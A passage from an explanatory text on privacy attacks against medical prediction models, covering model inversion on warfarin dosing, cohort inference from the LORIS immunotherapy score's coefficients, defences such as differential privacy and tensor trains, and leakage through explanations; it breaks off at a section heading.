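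| Version of VKORC1 | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with 20 mg | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 34% | 42 mg | 0.09 | 0.03 | 6% |
| A/G | 36% | 32 mg | 0.49 | 0.18 | 35% |
| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | 0.98 | 0.29 | 59% |

Without the formula, the insurer's best guess would be A/G, with a 36% chance of being right. Using the formula, the insurer would guess A/A instead, with a 59% chance of being right. The insurer would learn less from a more typical dose: if the man took 32 mg, the best guess would be A/G, with a 48% chance of being right.

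The table assumes that the insurer knows his CYP2C9 type, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that the insurer knows only that one patient in five has a slow variant, which lowers the predicted dose by 9 mg. For each version of VKORC1, the insurer then calculates one prediction without the variant and one with it, and weights their fits four to one. His low dose now has another possible cause, so the probability of A/A drops to 52%.

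Multiplying the shares together assumes that the inputs are independent. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) calls this a very strong assumption. For instance, the slow variants of CYP2C9 are rarer in most non-European groups. An attacker who knew the frequencies within the patient's group could probably guess better.

### How good the guesses were

Fredrikson and colleagues trained their own regression on 2,644 patients from the consortium's data, holding back another 853, instead of attacking the published formula. The data were already public in de-identified form, so the experiment did not expose anyone's private information. The dataset stood in for similar ones that researchers have to keep private while they publish the models.

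| What the attacker uses | VKORC1 guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the frequencies of the three versions | 36% |
| The dosing model, for patients outside the training data | About 55% |
| The dosing model, for patients in the training data | Up to 58% |
| A model trained specifically to predict VKORC1 | About 63% |

The dosing model therefore gave the attacker most of the predictive power of a model built to infer the genes. Inversion did better than the purpose-built model on AUC, which gives more credit for recognising the rarer versions of a gene.

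The attack failed on CYP2C9. Always guessing the most common genotype was right for 75% of patients, and neither inversion nor a model built to predict the genotype was right more often. An input is hard to recover from a published model when it changes the output for only a few people.

The harm here is probably slight. The guess about VKORC1 is wrong at least four times in ten, and the gene matters in this case mainly because it affects how people respond to warfarin, which the dose already shows. The attacker also has to know the patient's stable dose, which is itself medical information. But the same method would work on a gene that affected both the dose of some drug and the risk of dementia, and patients would have much more reason to object.

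### The cost of privacy in simulated trials

The second half of the study tested whether differential privacy, which uses calibrated noise to limit the influence of any one patient's record, could prevent the attack without making the doses worse. Fredrikson and colleagues tried two methods: one added noise to the function that the regression minimises, and the other generated a noisy artificial dataset and trained an ordinary regression on it. They trained 100 models with each method at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100.

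With the first method and ε at 1 or below, the attack worked no better on training patients than on others. At ε = 1, it beat guessing from frequencies by only about five percentage points. At ε = 5, the attack again guessed training patients' genes more accurately than other patients', and by ε = 20 it worked about as well as on a model with no protection. The artificial datasets revealed more about VKORC1 at every value of ε.

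To find out what the noise would do to patients, the researchers simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the 853 they had held back and used a mathematical model of the body to predict how each patient's blood would respond to warfarin over 90 days. One group started on a fixed 10 mg a day, the standard practice. The ordinary genetic model set the second group's starting dose, and a differentially private one set the third's. Simulated doctors then measured the patients' clotting and adjusted the doses by rules from a real trial. The researchers used published figures to convert the clotting results into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

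When ε was 5 or less, patients dosed by the private models generally did worse than patients on the fixed dose, with up to 1.26 times the risk of a bad outcome. At ε = 20 and above, the private models seemed to do somewhat better than the fixed dose, but they hardly kept patients' genes private. Fredrikson and colleagues found no value of ε that made the models both safe and private.

A hospital that wanted to protect its patients' genes could keep using the fixed dose, which requires no genetic data and reveals nothing. Its patients would then lose whatever benefit the ordinary genetic model would have given them. The 1.26 figure does not measure that loss, because it describes a bad private model that the hospital would not have to use. The benefit of the ordinary model was uncertain in 2014, and Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that randomised trials had not yet confirmed that genetic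 information helps.

### McSherry's objection

In June 2016 Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, published the blog post "Statistical inference considered harmful". Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang (2022) list it in *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) cite it in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* for the view that model inversion does not necessarily breach anyone's privacy. They argue that the link between VKORC1 and the dose is a scientific fact that holds for all patients, including those whose records the researchers never saw. The attack works almost as well on outsiders as on participants, so it mostly reveals facts about warfarin and very little about who took part.

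For patients in the training data, the model raised the attacker's accuracy at inferring their genes from 36% to 58%, a gain of 22 percentage points. The gain was about 19 points for patients outside the training data, so about three points depended on the patient's own record being included.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), a statement by ten privacy experts, makes the same distinction with a simpler example. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. The studies did not violate his privacy, because researchers finished them before he was born. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack," they write. They were defending the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy after critics found that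 the protected census data still allowed accurate guesses about voters' race from their surnames and addresses.

The disagreement is about which two situations to compare. An older tradition compares what an attacker knows about a person before and after a release. The smoking studies violate privacy by that standard, which is why *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls the comparison problematic. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict version, in which a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet this standard. Differential privacy instead compares a release that includes the person's record with one that does not.

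The same distinction helps to explain the simulated trials. If the attack became much less accurate at ε = 1 even on outsiders, the noise had probably blurred the general relationship between gene and dose, which would also have made the doses worse. A better method may not avoid this problem, because a private model that used VKORC1 to predict doses accurately would also let an attacker work back from the dose to the gene. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* tests one candidate, a newer form of private regression, on the same warfarin data. *Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction* aims for the most accurate models possible at a small ε, partly to resist inversion.

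Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that restricting access may be the best answer where privacy and usefulness conflict this badly. Restricting access to the warfarin model would achieve little, because the medical literature already reports that each A allele lowers the dose by about 28%. An attacker who knew this could make much the same guess without the model. The 36% baseline leaves this information out, so comparing the model with it exaggerates how much the model gave away.

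### What survives of the privacy claim

The three-point gap between participants and outsiders persisted on average when the researchers divided the patients into training and test groups in 100 other ways (p < 0.01), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Shokri and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, and point out that it can be measured only afterwards, by someone who already knows who was in the training data. An attacker could not tell which guesses had benefited. Still, the model could have revealed much more about a few patients than the average suggests. Differential privacy can solve this part of the problem.

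There is also reason to care about the other 19 points. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode for the view that an inference about a population is a privacy risk whenever it leads to more accurate guesses about an individual, whether or not that person's data went into the model. This seems right from the patient's point of view. It doesn't help the man in the example that the insurer could have guessed his gene just as well if he had never joined the study.

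However, the two problems call for different remedies. A hospital can protect its participants by changing how it trains a model, and a nervous patient can refuse to take part, but neither step prevents inferences from a general medical fact. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it may be impossible to prevent model inversion when a model rests on such facts. A legislature can forbid insurers and employers to act on these inferences. Without such a law, someone has to decide whether the knowledge is worth publishing, and a formula that helps doctors avoid strokes and bleeding usually is.

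### What later studies found

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended model inversion to other kinds of model, including face recognition, and gave the term a second meaning. In the face recognition attack, the attacker looks for an image that the model confidently assigns to a particular person. The result can be a recognisable face, because every training image under that person's name shows the same person. Shokri and colleagues tried this on a model that sorts pictures into categories such as airplanes and cats, and got blurs that matched no actual picture. They say that on the warfarin model it would produce an average of many patients' genomes. The face results are therefore weak evidence about medical models in which each output covers many patients.

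Jayaraman and Evans returned to the original kind of attack and tested how much the model contributes to it. They compared attacks with imputation, the statistical practice of filling in missing data from patterns in similar records. In Texas hospital data, imputation and always guessing the most common ethnicity were each right 72% of the time, while the best black-box attack was right 74% of the time. Several earlier attacks did worse than the constant guess. McSherry's point seems to apply well beyond warfarin, since attackers rarely learned anything from black-box attacks that they could not have learned from similar data without the model.

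The results were different when the attacker had white-box access. Jayaraman and Evans designed an attack that searches a neural network for the neurons most closely associated with the sensitive value. In one test, the attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what share of them were Hispanic.

| Similar records the attacker already has | Imputation, without the model | Black-box access | White-box access |
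|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model was almost useless to an attacker who already had 5,000 similar records, but reading its parameters doubled the success rate of an attacker who had only 50. Differentially private training did not prevent this, because the attackers again extracted mostly general information about the population. The kind of access matters little for a linear formula, since a few queries reveal the coefficients. But a hospital that publishes a neural network's parameters may give outsiders who have little data much more information than it would by letting them send queries.

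## LORIS, a public immunotherapy score that gives away its training cohort

The attack on the warfarin model mostly revealed facts about warfarin that hold for patients everywhere, but a published formula can also reveal whose records its developers used. LORIS (logistic regression-based immunotherapy-response score) predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help immune cells kill cancer cells. Anyone can use it on a US government website, and its developers recommend it partly because people can see how it works.

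### Why the developers chose a readable formula

Most patients do not have a lasting response to checkpoint inhibitors. Reynolds explains in *Can AI Help Predict Which Cancer Patients Should Be Treated with Immunotherapy?* that the drugs are also expensive and can have deadly side effects. US regulators have approved two tests for choosing patients, one of which counts the mutations in the tumour, but both are often misleading.

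Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy*, compared 20 machine-learning models. They trained them on 964 patients who received the drugs at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York between 2015 and 2017, and held back 515 who received them there in 2018. They chose a logistic regression with six inputs:

S = 0.0371 × mutations − 0.8775 × earlier treatment + 0.5382 × albumin − 0.033 × NLR + 0.0049 × age + cancer type − 2.0886

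LORIS = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Mutations are counted per million letters of tumour DNA. Earlier treatment is 1 if the patient has already had chemotherapy or a targeted drug, and 0 otherwise. Albumin is a blood protein, in g/dL, and NLR is the ratio of two kinds of white blood cell, a marker of inflammation. Each cancer type adds a fixed amount, from −1.1169 for pancreatic cancer to 0.55 for oesophageal cancer. (The formula also caps extreme values, so that it treats an age of 90 as 85.)

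One of the paper's examples is a 64-year-old with melanoma, 21 mutations, an albumin of 4.8, an NLR of 4.7 and no earlier treatment. For this patient, S is 1.42 and the score is 0.81. With earlier chemotherapy, the score would be 0.63. The training procedure gave the minority who responded as much total weight as the majority who did not, so the score is not the chance of a response. In the data, patients with scores above 0.70 had a better than even chance of responding, and those with scores below 0.27 had less than a one in ten chance.

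On the 515 later patients, LORIS had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the mutation count alone. None of the more complicated models did better than LORIS. A random forest with the same six inputs reached 0.74, but it had scored 0.86 on its training patients, a clear sign of overfitting. LORIS had scored 0.74 on its training patients, so it had hardly overfitted.

The National Cancer Institute's *Interpretable AI Helps Predict the Effectiveness of Immunotherapy* calls LORIS a "white box" and tells readers that they "don't have to wonder how the models reach their conclusions". The formula does let people question the model. It shows, for example, that earlier treatment lowers the score as much as a 1.6-point drop in albumin does. Chang and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may weaken the immune system, but they also warn that treatment history partly reflects doctors' decisions, and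 may matter less as more patients receive immunotherapy first. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data had the same kind of problem. Chang and colleagues therefore also published a version without treatment history, which was only slightly less accurate.

LORIS is still a research tool. The National Cancer Institute's *NIH scientists develop AI tool to predict how cancer patients will respond* calls for larger prospective studies, and the *LORIS* web tool carries a warning that no regulator has approved it.

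### How exact scores reveal the coefficients

The developers published the coefficients of LORIS, but keeping them secret would not have helped much if the website gave exact scores. Anyone could have worked them out by undoing the squeeze from total to probability, as the doctor did with the hidden heart formula. For two patients who differ in only one input:

coefficient = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))] / (x₁ − x₂)

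Here p₁ and p₂ are the two outputs, and x₁ and x₂ are the two values of the input.

Suppose a secret model predicts recovery after surgery from grip strength in kilograms and days already spent in hospital. (The model is invented.) Someone enters three imaginary patients:

| Grip strength | Days in hospital | Exact output | Total before the squeeze | Output in whole percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
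| 20 kg | 5 | 0.7311 | 1 | 73% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 0.8808 | 2 | 88% |
| 20 kg | 10 | 0.5000 | 0 | 50% |

Twenty more kilograms of grip add 1 to the total, so the coefficient for grip is 0.05. Five more days subtract 1, so the coefficient for days is −0.2. The constant must then be 1 − 0.05 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. The whole model can be recovered from three queries, and in general a model with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

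Rounding makes this less exact, but often not by much. If outputs are rounded to whole percents, the first two patients' outputs still narrow the coefficient for grip to between 0.046 and 0.054. If the second patient had a grip of 21 kg instead of 40 kg, the output would be 74%, and the coefficient could be anything from 0 to 0.10. Rounding protects the coefficients much better when the person asking can make only small changes to the inputs.

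This shortcut was not available for COMPAS, because outsiders could not enter invented defendants.

### Recognising a cohort by its coefficients

The coefficients depend on the patients in the training data. If patients with high albumin happened to do unusually well at one hospital, a model trained there will have a larger coefficient for albumin than a model trained elsewhere. One coefficient gives little information about where it came from, but a list of 22 can be quite distinctive.

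Pareja Monturiol, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Interpretable Clinical Prediction with Quantum-Inspired Tensor Train Models*, tested whether someone could use such a list to work out which groups of patients, or cohorts, a model's developers had used. This is membership inference about groups instead of individuals. They assumed that the attacker has the records of six candidate cohorts and knows how the developers train their models. The attack has four steps:

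1. Train many models on every possible combination of the six cohorts. There are 63 combinations, and the researchers trained 100 logistic regressions on each with each of nine settings, for a total of 56,700. Researchers call these practice models shadow models.
2. Record the coefficients of each shadow model and the cohorts behind it.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the cohorts from the coefficients. It gives a separate score between 0 and 1 for each cohort, so it can recognise combinations as well as single cohorts.
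4. Give this network the coefficients of the real model.

An attacker without the coefficients can do the same with the model's outputs. For this attack, the researchers ran each shadow model on the same 100 patients and trained the network on the 100 scores from each.

They tried the attack on the coefficients in LORIS's published formula and on their own reconstruction of them from the website, which shows rounded probabilities of a response instead of exact scores. The table gives the network's score for each cohort.

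| Cohort | Patients | Did LORIS train on it? | Published coefficients | Reconstructed coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan Kettering, 2015–2017 | 964 | Yes | 1.0000 | 0.9944 |
| Sloan Kettering, 2018 | 515 | No | 0.0007 | 0.8138 |
| Sloan Kettering, additional patients | 453 | No | 0.0001 | 0.0440 |
| Sloan Kettering, brain tumours and cancers of unknown origin | 104 | No | 0.0000 | 0.0173 |
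| South Korea, lung cancer | 198 | No | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| San Diego, eight cancer types | 35 | No | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |

With the published coefficients, the attack classified all six cohorts correctly. With the reconstructed coefficients, it also pointed to the correct cohort, but an attacker who treated any score above 0.5 as a sign of membership would have wrongly concluded that the 2018 patients were in the training data too. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues think this happened because the 2018 patients and the training cohort came from the same patient population. The attack on the website therefore identified the hospital more reliably than the exact set of patients.

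LORIS is equally accurate on the patients it was trained on and on new patients, but this doesn't rule out a leak. A cohort can shift the coefficients by a small, recognisable amount without making the model noticeably better at predicting its own patients. Comparing accuracy on the two groups, which people often do to check for memorisation, can therefore miss this kind of leak.

### Thirty-five patients among a thousand

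For a harder test, the researchers then trained some models on the 964 Sloan Kettering patients alone and others on the same patients plus the 35 from San Diego, who made up only 3.5% of the combined data. They checked whether the attacker could tell the two kinds of model apart. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Attacker sees only "above 0.5" or "below 0.5" | Attacker sees exact scores | Attacker sees the parameters |
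|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one training run | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| Logistic regression, average of 60 runs | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Small neural network, one training run | 53% | 46% | 52% |

The averaged models revealed the 35 patients every time. Averaging is common because it makes a model depend less on chance in any one run. In cross-validation, developers divide the patients into parts, train on all but one part and test on that part, repeating this for each part. This is a good way to compare models. Chang and colleagues also used it to produce the final formula, by averaging the coefficients from 10,000 training runs, each on a random 80% of the patients.

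Averaging coefficients over many runs makes the small cohort's influence easier to detect, because it reduces the random variation between runs but preserves the cohort's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the albumin coefficient averages about 0.54 without the small cohort and 0.50 with it, and that single runs vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.04. An attacker who sees the coefficient from one run, and guesses that the cohort was included if it is below 0.52, is right 69% of the time. If the developers average 60 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.04 / √60, or about 0.005, while the gap between 0.54 and 0.50 stays the same. The attacker is then right more than 99.9% of the time.

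Patients gained almost nothing in return. Averaged and single-run models trained on the 964 patients had the same AUC to two decimal places on five of the six cohorts, and the averaged model did slightly worse on the sixth, the San Diego patients. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to choose a model but not releasing the average.

All 35 patients in the San Diego cohort had received earlier treatment. The original study had not recorded their albumin or NLR, so Chang and colleagues gave every patient the same average values. These differences may have made the cohort easier or harder to detect than 35 ordinary patients would be.

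### Does a readable model leak more?

In the test with 35 patients, the readable model, a logistic regression, leaked more than the opaque one, a neural network. The network had 818 parameters and two hidden layers of 19 units each, and the attacker could do no better than guess from either its outputs or its parameters. One reason is probably that training starts from random numbers and processes the patients in random order, which may change the network more than 35 extra patients do. The same network can also have many different lists of parameters, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list but not the predictions. A logistic regression has one coefficient for each input, always in the same place.

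Comparing 100% with 52% overstates the difference, because the researchers did not average any neural networks. In single runs, which are a fairer comparison, the attacker was right 71% of the time with the regression's parameters and 52% with the network's.

The network was much worse at hiding whether large cohorts were in the training data. When the researchers went back to all 63 combinations, an attacker using the network's exact scores was right more than 99% of the time for each of the three largest cohorts, which is similar to the result for the regression. Across all six cohorts, the attacker was right 86% of the time with the network's scores and 91% with those of a single-run regression.

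Anyone who has the network's parameters can also run it and use its exact scores, so releasing the parameters is not safer. The attack on the raw parameters got only 63% of answers right, but this shows only that this particular attack extracted little information from them.

The result shows that having fewer parameters in which to store information does not automatically make a short, readable formula safer. It does not show that hospitals should prefer opaque models for privacy, because it is about groups of patients, and opaque models can leak more than readable ones when an attack targets individuals.

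### What protection costs

The researchers compared two defences: differential privacy and their own method, which rebuilds the model as a "tensor train". The table gives the AUC on the 515 patients from 2018 for models trained on the 964 earlier patients. It also gives the share of correct answers about all six cohorts across the 63 combinations. Each model comes from a single run, except the one marked as averaged.

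| Model | AUC on new patients | Attack using exact scores | Attack using parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 91% | 93% |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 0.75 | 99% | 100% |
| Differentially private regression, ε = 100 | 0.75 | 86% | 87% |
| Differentially private regression, ε = 10 | 0.73 | 78% | 64% |
| Differentially private regression, ε = 1 | 0.57 | 58% | 52% |
| Differentially private regression, ε = 0.1 | 0.49 | 54% | 51% |
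| Tensor train made from a regression | 0.69 | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 86% | 63% |
| Differentially private network, ε ≈ 10 | 0.63 | 67% | 50% |
| Tensor train made from a neural network | 0.69 | 62% | 51% |

At ε = 1, differential privacy nearly stopped the attack on the regression, but the model became almost useless. Doctors would do better with the mutation count alone, which had an AUC of 0.65 on the same patients. At ε = 10, the model was nearly as accurate as the original, but the attacker still got 78% of the answers right using the model's scores. The warfarin study also found no setting that was both private and useful.

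Differential privacy's guarantee is even weaker here than the values of ε suggest, because it limits the effect of one person's record. For a group of 35, the limit at ε = 1 is only as strong as ε = 35 would be for one person, which is no real protection. The noise defeated this attack at ε = 1, but the guarantee did not ensure that. Developers who use differential privacy also have to give up averaging over many noisy models, because it cancels the noise.

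### A model with scrambled parameters

The tensor train, a chain of matrices, is an attempt to keep a model readable while hiding its parameters. The idea comes from quantum physics, where researchers use these chains to describe systems of many particles, but it runs on an ordinary computer. *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability* (Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García, 2025) describes how to build one from an existing model using only its outputs and a small set of sample inputs.

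In the LORIS experiments, the researchers first replaced the original model's scores with coarser ones. In the strictest version, which the table shows, they kept only whether each score was above or below 0.5. They then fitted a tensor train to these coarse outputs. It has one small matrix for each input and one for the outcome, and calculates its result by multiplying them all together:

f(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = G₁(x₁) × G₂(x₂) × … × G_N(x_N)

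Each matrix G depends on the value of its own input. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is one number.

Finally, they scrambled the matrices. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 4 and then by 1.5. In the same way, one can multiply a matrix in the chain by some other matrix M and the next one by the inverse of M:

G₁ × G₂ = (G₁ × M) × (M⁻¹ × G₂)

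The predictions stay the same while the parameters change completely. If the developers choose each M at random, no one can learn anything about the model from the published numbers that they couldn't learn from its outputs.

Nobody can read these matrices as a doctor reads the LORIS formula, but their structure makes it easy to calculate certain summaries exactly, such as how much the prediction changes when albumin rises by one unit, averaged over all values of the other inputs. For a tensor train built from a logistic regression, these summaries matched the regression's coefficients almost perfectly after rescaling. The same calculation works on a tensor train built from a neural network, which has no such coefficients.

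Researchers can also fix one input, such as cancer type, and see how much the others matter within that group. For pancreatic cancer, the other inputs hardly mattered, because none of the pancreatic cancer patients among the 964 had responded and the model gave all such patients a low chance. A doctor should know this, because it means the model has learned nothing about which pancreatic patients might benefit. But it also lets anyone who knows that a neighbour with pancreatic cancer was in this cohort conclude that the neighbour's treatment failed.

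Scrambling protected the neural network's parameters well, and the attacker got only 51% of answers right. It protected the regression much less, because an attacker can ignore the scrambled matrices, query the tensor train and estimate the original model's coefficients. This attack got 75% of answers right. Using the tensor train's exact scores raised that to 82%, the same as using the original regression's yes-or-no verdicts, which makes sense because the researchers had built the tensor train from those verdicts. For a regression, the protection therefore comes mostly from coarsening the scores, and finer scores weaken it. With ten levels instead of two, the AUC rose to 0.72, but the attack using exact scores also improved, to 87%.

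Pareja Monturiol and colleagues conclude that tensor trains offer the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Their figures support this for neural networks, but for logistic regression, differential privacy at ε = 10 gave a higher AUC than the strictest tensor train. It also leaked less through both exact scores and coefficients. The tensor train did better only against an attacker who sees yes-or-no verdicts.

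More fundamentally, it is hard to hide a regression's coefficients and keep the model readable, because the coefficients a doctor wants to know also identify the cohort. A summary that accurately tells the doctor how much albumin matters also gives an attacker a good estimate of the albumin coefficient.

### How much harm the leak could do

In LORIS's case, the attack revealed nothing new, because Chang and colleagues had named the training cohort in their paper and de-identified records of all six cohorts were already public. The Galaxy Project's machine-learning tutorial, *Galaxy Tabular Learner*, uses the LORIS data. Withholding the formula would have made errors harder to find without keeping any patient information secret.

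To train the shadow models, the attacker also needs complete records for every candidate cohort, including which patients responded. Someone with these records usually knows more about the patients' health than the attack could add. The attacker must also include the right cohorts among the candidates. If the developers had used a seventh cohort that the attacker had never seen, the network would still have returned six scores, and some of them might have been high.

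The attack also did not identify any individual. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a whole cohort is easier than recognising one person, but argue that a small cohort can still be sensitive. That is true in some cases. If a hospital had secretly sold a company the records of a small addiction clinic, a former partner with a copy of those records could find this out from the company's model. But patients might be glad if someone found out, and the hospital could use the same method to check whether a company had trained on its records without permission. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also argue that detecting 35 patients comes close to detecting one. This remains a guess, since one patient changes the coefficients much less than 35 do.

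An easy first step for a developer who needs to keep a cohort confidential is to release the coefficients from a single training run instead of an average. This would have cut detection of the 35 patients from 100% to 71% with practically no loss of accuracy, and doctors could still have read the formula.

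## Explanations that reveal hospital records

The LORIS formula is public. A more cautious hospital can keep its model's parameters private and use a post-hoc method such as LIME or SHAP to explain each prediction to patients. These explanations can still expose what the hospital meant to keep private, because they come from the model and sometimes from the training records themselves.

### The most similar past case

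Some models contain their training records. A nearest-neighbour model has no formula for the outcome. It stores past patients' records, finds the ones most like the new patient, and predicts whatever happened to them. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups of patients. If the boundary is curved, the model normally has to keep the training records that lie closest to it or on the wrong side, because every prediction uses them:

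score(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Each xᵢ is a stored patient's record, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the patient's group, αᵢ is a weight, K measures how similar two records are, and b is a constant. Anyone who receives the model file receives these patients' measurements. (If the boundary is straight, the developers can combine the records into one list of coefficients and delete them.)

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), lists nearest-neighbour models among those that people can understand without a separate explanation. A hospital can explain such a model's prediction just by showing the records of the similar patients it was based on, but showing those records breaches the patients' privacy.

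Suppose a hospital predicts in this way whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days. It measures the distance between two patients as:

d = √[(age difference / 10)² + (difference in days / 5)² + (difference in earlier admissions)²]

The new patient is 41, spent six days in hospital and has one earlier admission. (The patients are invented.)

| Past patient | Age | Days in hospital | Earlier admissions | Distance | Rest of the record |
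|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 7 | 1 | 0.28 | Woman, alcohol dependence, readmitted after 9 days |
| B | 52 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | Man, asthma, not readmitted |
| C | 67 | 12 | 3 | 3.49 | Woman, heart failure, readmitted after 20 days |

The screen predicts a readmission and displays A's record, without her name, as the most similar past case. The new patient recognizes a colleague who is 43 and spent a week in hospital last spring, and now knows about her drinking. Someone who already suspected something could look for her record deliberately, by entering 43, 7 and 1, getting a distance of zero, and reading the rest.

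*Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) raises the same problem for scans and concludes that hospitals must alter the images before showing them. Altering them seems right if patients or outsiders will see them, but a doctor who is already allowed to open patient A's file learns nothing improper from seeing the unaltered images.

### How gradients reveal who was in the training data

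Most explanations only give each input a number for how much it affected the model's output, and contain no records. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) reported the first extensive test of whether such explanations leak information about the training data, and much of the later research builds on its attacks.

Two of the six data sets are medical. One, called Hospital, has 101,766 records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals and hospital networks, and the model predicts readmission within 30 days. The other covers 67,330 hospital stays in Texas, and the model predicts the patient's main procedure from the 100 most common. The remaining four contain shoppers' purchases, census records (Adult) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

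They concentrated on gradient explanations, which show how fast the model's output changes as each input increases. Training makes the model more confident on the records it learns from, and when a model is confident, small changes to the inputs hardly change its output. The numbers in the explanation are then all close to zero, so they differ little from one another.

The woman whose unusual heart record the neural network had memorised illustrates this. The slope of a probability p is the slope of the score behind it multiplied by p(1 − p). Suppose that near her record the score rises by 0.8 per decade of age, 0.3 per 10 mmHg of blood pressure and 0.5 per mmol/L of cholesterol, whether or not her record was in the training data.

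| Was she in the training data? | Her predicted risk | p(1 − p) | Explanation (age, blood pressure, cholesterol) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.016, 0.006, 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| No | 30% | 0.21 | 0.168, 0.063, 0.105 | 0.0056 |

The variance (here, the sum of squared differences from the average) is about 115 times smaller if she was in the training data. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the variance is below 0.001 classifies her correctly. The attacker doesn't need to know whether she developed heart disease, and hiding the exact probability doesn't prevent the attack.

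Shokri and colleagues ran up to 100 attacks on each data set. Half of the records the attacker examined came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Inputs | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
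| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

The Hospital and Adult models had hardly overfitted, so they could reveal little about which records were in their training data. The photograph models had overfitted badly, but gradients vary so much from one picture to the next that the variation hides the signs of membership. The number of inputs also matters. On artificial data, there was almost no link between gradients and membership with fewer than about 100 inputs, and a clear one with 1,000 to 10,000.

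An attacker who could already calculate the model's loss on a record gained nothing from the explanation. The explanation is therefore mainly another way to get the same information, and it matters most when a hospital prevents attackers from calculating the loss by hiding its model's probabilities.

The attack also failed on LIME and on SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of a record. Shokri and colleagues think this is because both methods query the model on artificial records unlike its training records. They regard this as both a flaw and a protection, since a faithful explanation of a model that has memorised a patient's record should reflect the memorisation. The LIME test was small, however, and the ordinary gradient attack also failed at that scale on the purchase data.

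### Explanations by influential record

Another method explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. A record's influence is measured by how much the loss on the prediction changes when the model is retrained without that record. Shokri and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions, each trained on 2,000 patients from the Hospital data, on which the gradient attack had failed.

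The simplest attack is to enter a patient's record and see whether the explanation displays that same record. It often does, because a record in the training data tends to influence the prediction for that patient. When the explanation displayed five records, this attack exposed 63% of the training patients. It produced no false alarms, since the method only displays records from the training data.

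| Patients | Share of the data | Exposed when 1 record is shown | When 5 are shown | When 10 are shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Aged 0–10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Aged 10–20 | 0.7% | 23% | 62% | 95% |
| White | 75% | 32% | 62% | 74% |
| African American | 19% | 36% | 66% | 78% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 40% | 61% | 77% |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |

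Young children were the most exposed, but each model had only about four of them, and the researchers call these findings preliminary. The differences between the larger ethnic groups were small. Small groups are not always more exposed. The people at risk seem to be those who do not fit the general pattern. In the census data, only 1% of people under 20 were exposed when five records were shown, compared with 21% of people overall. Almost no one under 20 earned over $50,000, so the model could predict their incomes from the general pattern.

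An attacker who starts without any patient's record can still collect some, for example by entering each record shown in an explanation as a new query to reveal more. On the Hospital data, this typically recovers slightly more than the largest group of records that all lead to one another, which averaged 228 of the 2,000. About 727 never appeared in the explanation of any other training record, so this method could not reach them.

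The second way is to find and enter queries that the records already found don't influence, so that a new record has to appear. This recovered 1,790 of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers, but only about 81 of the 2,000 patient records. The method can find only roughly as many records as there are numbers describing each one, and each patient was described by 127.

Few hospitals are likely to offer explanations of this kind, because calculating exact influences requires retraining the model once for every patient. But a hospital that offered them would disclose complete patient records.

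### When the explanation exposes the person it is about

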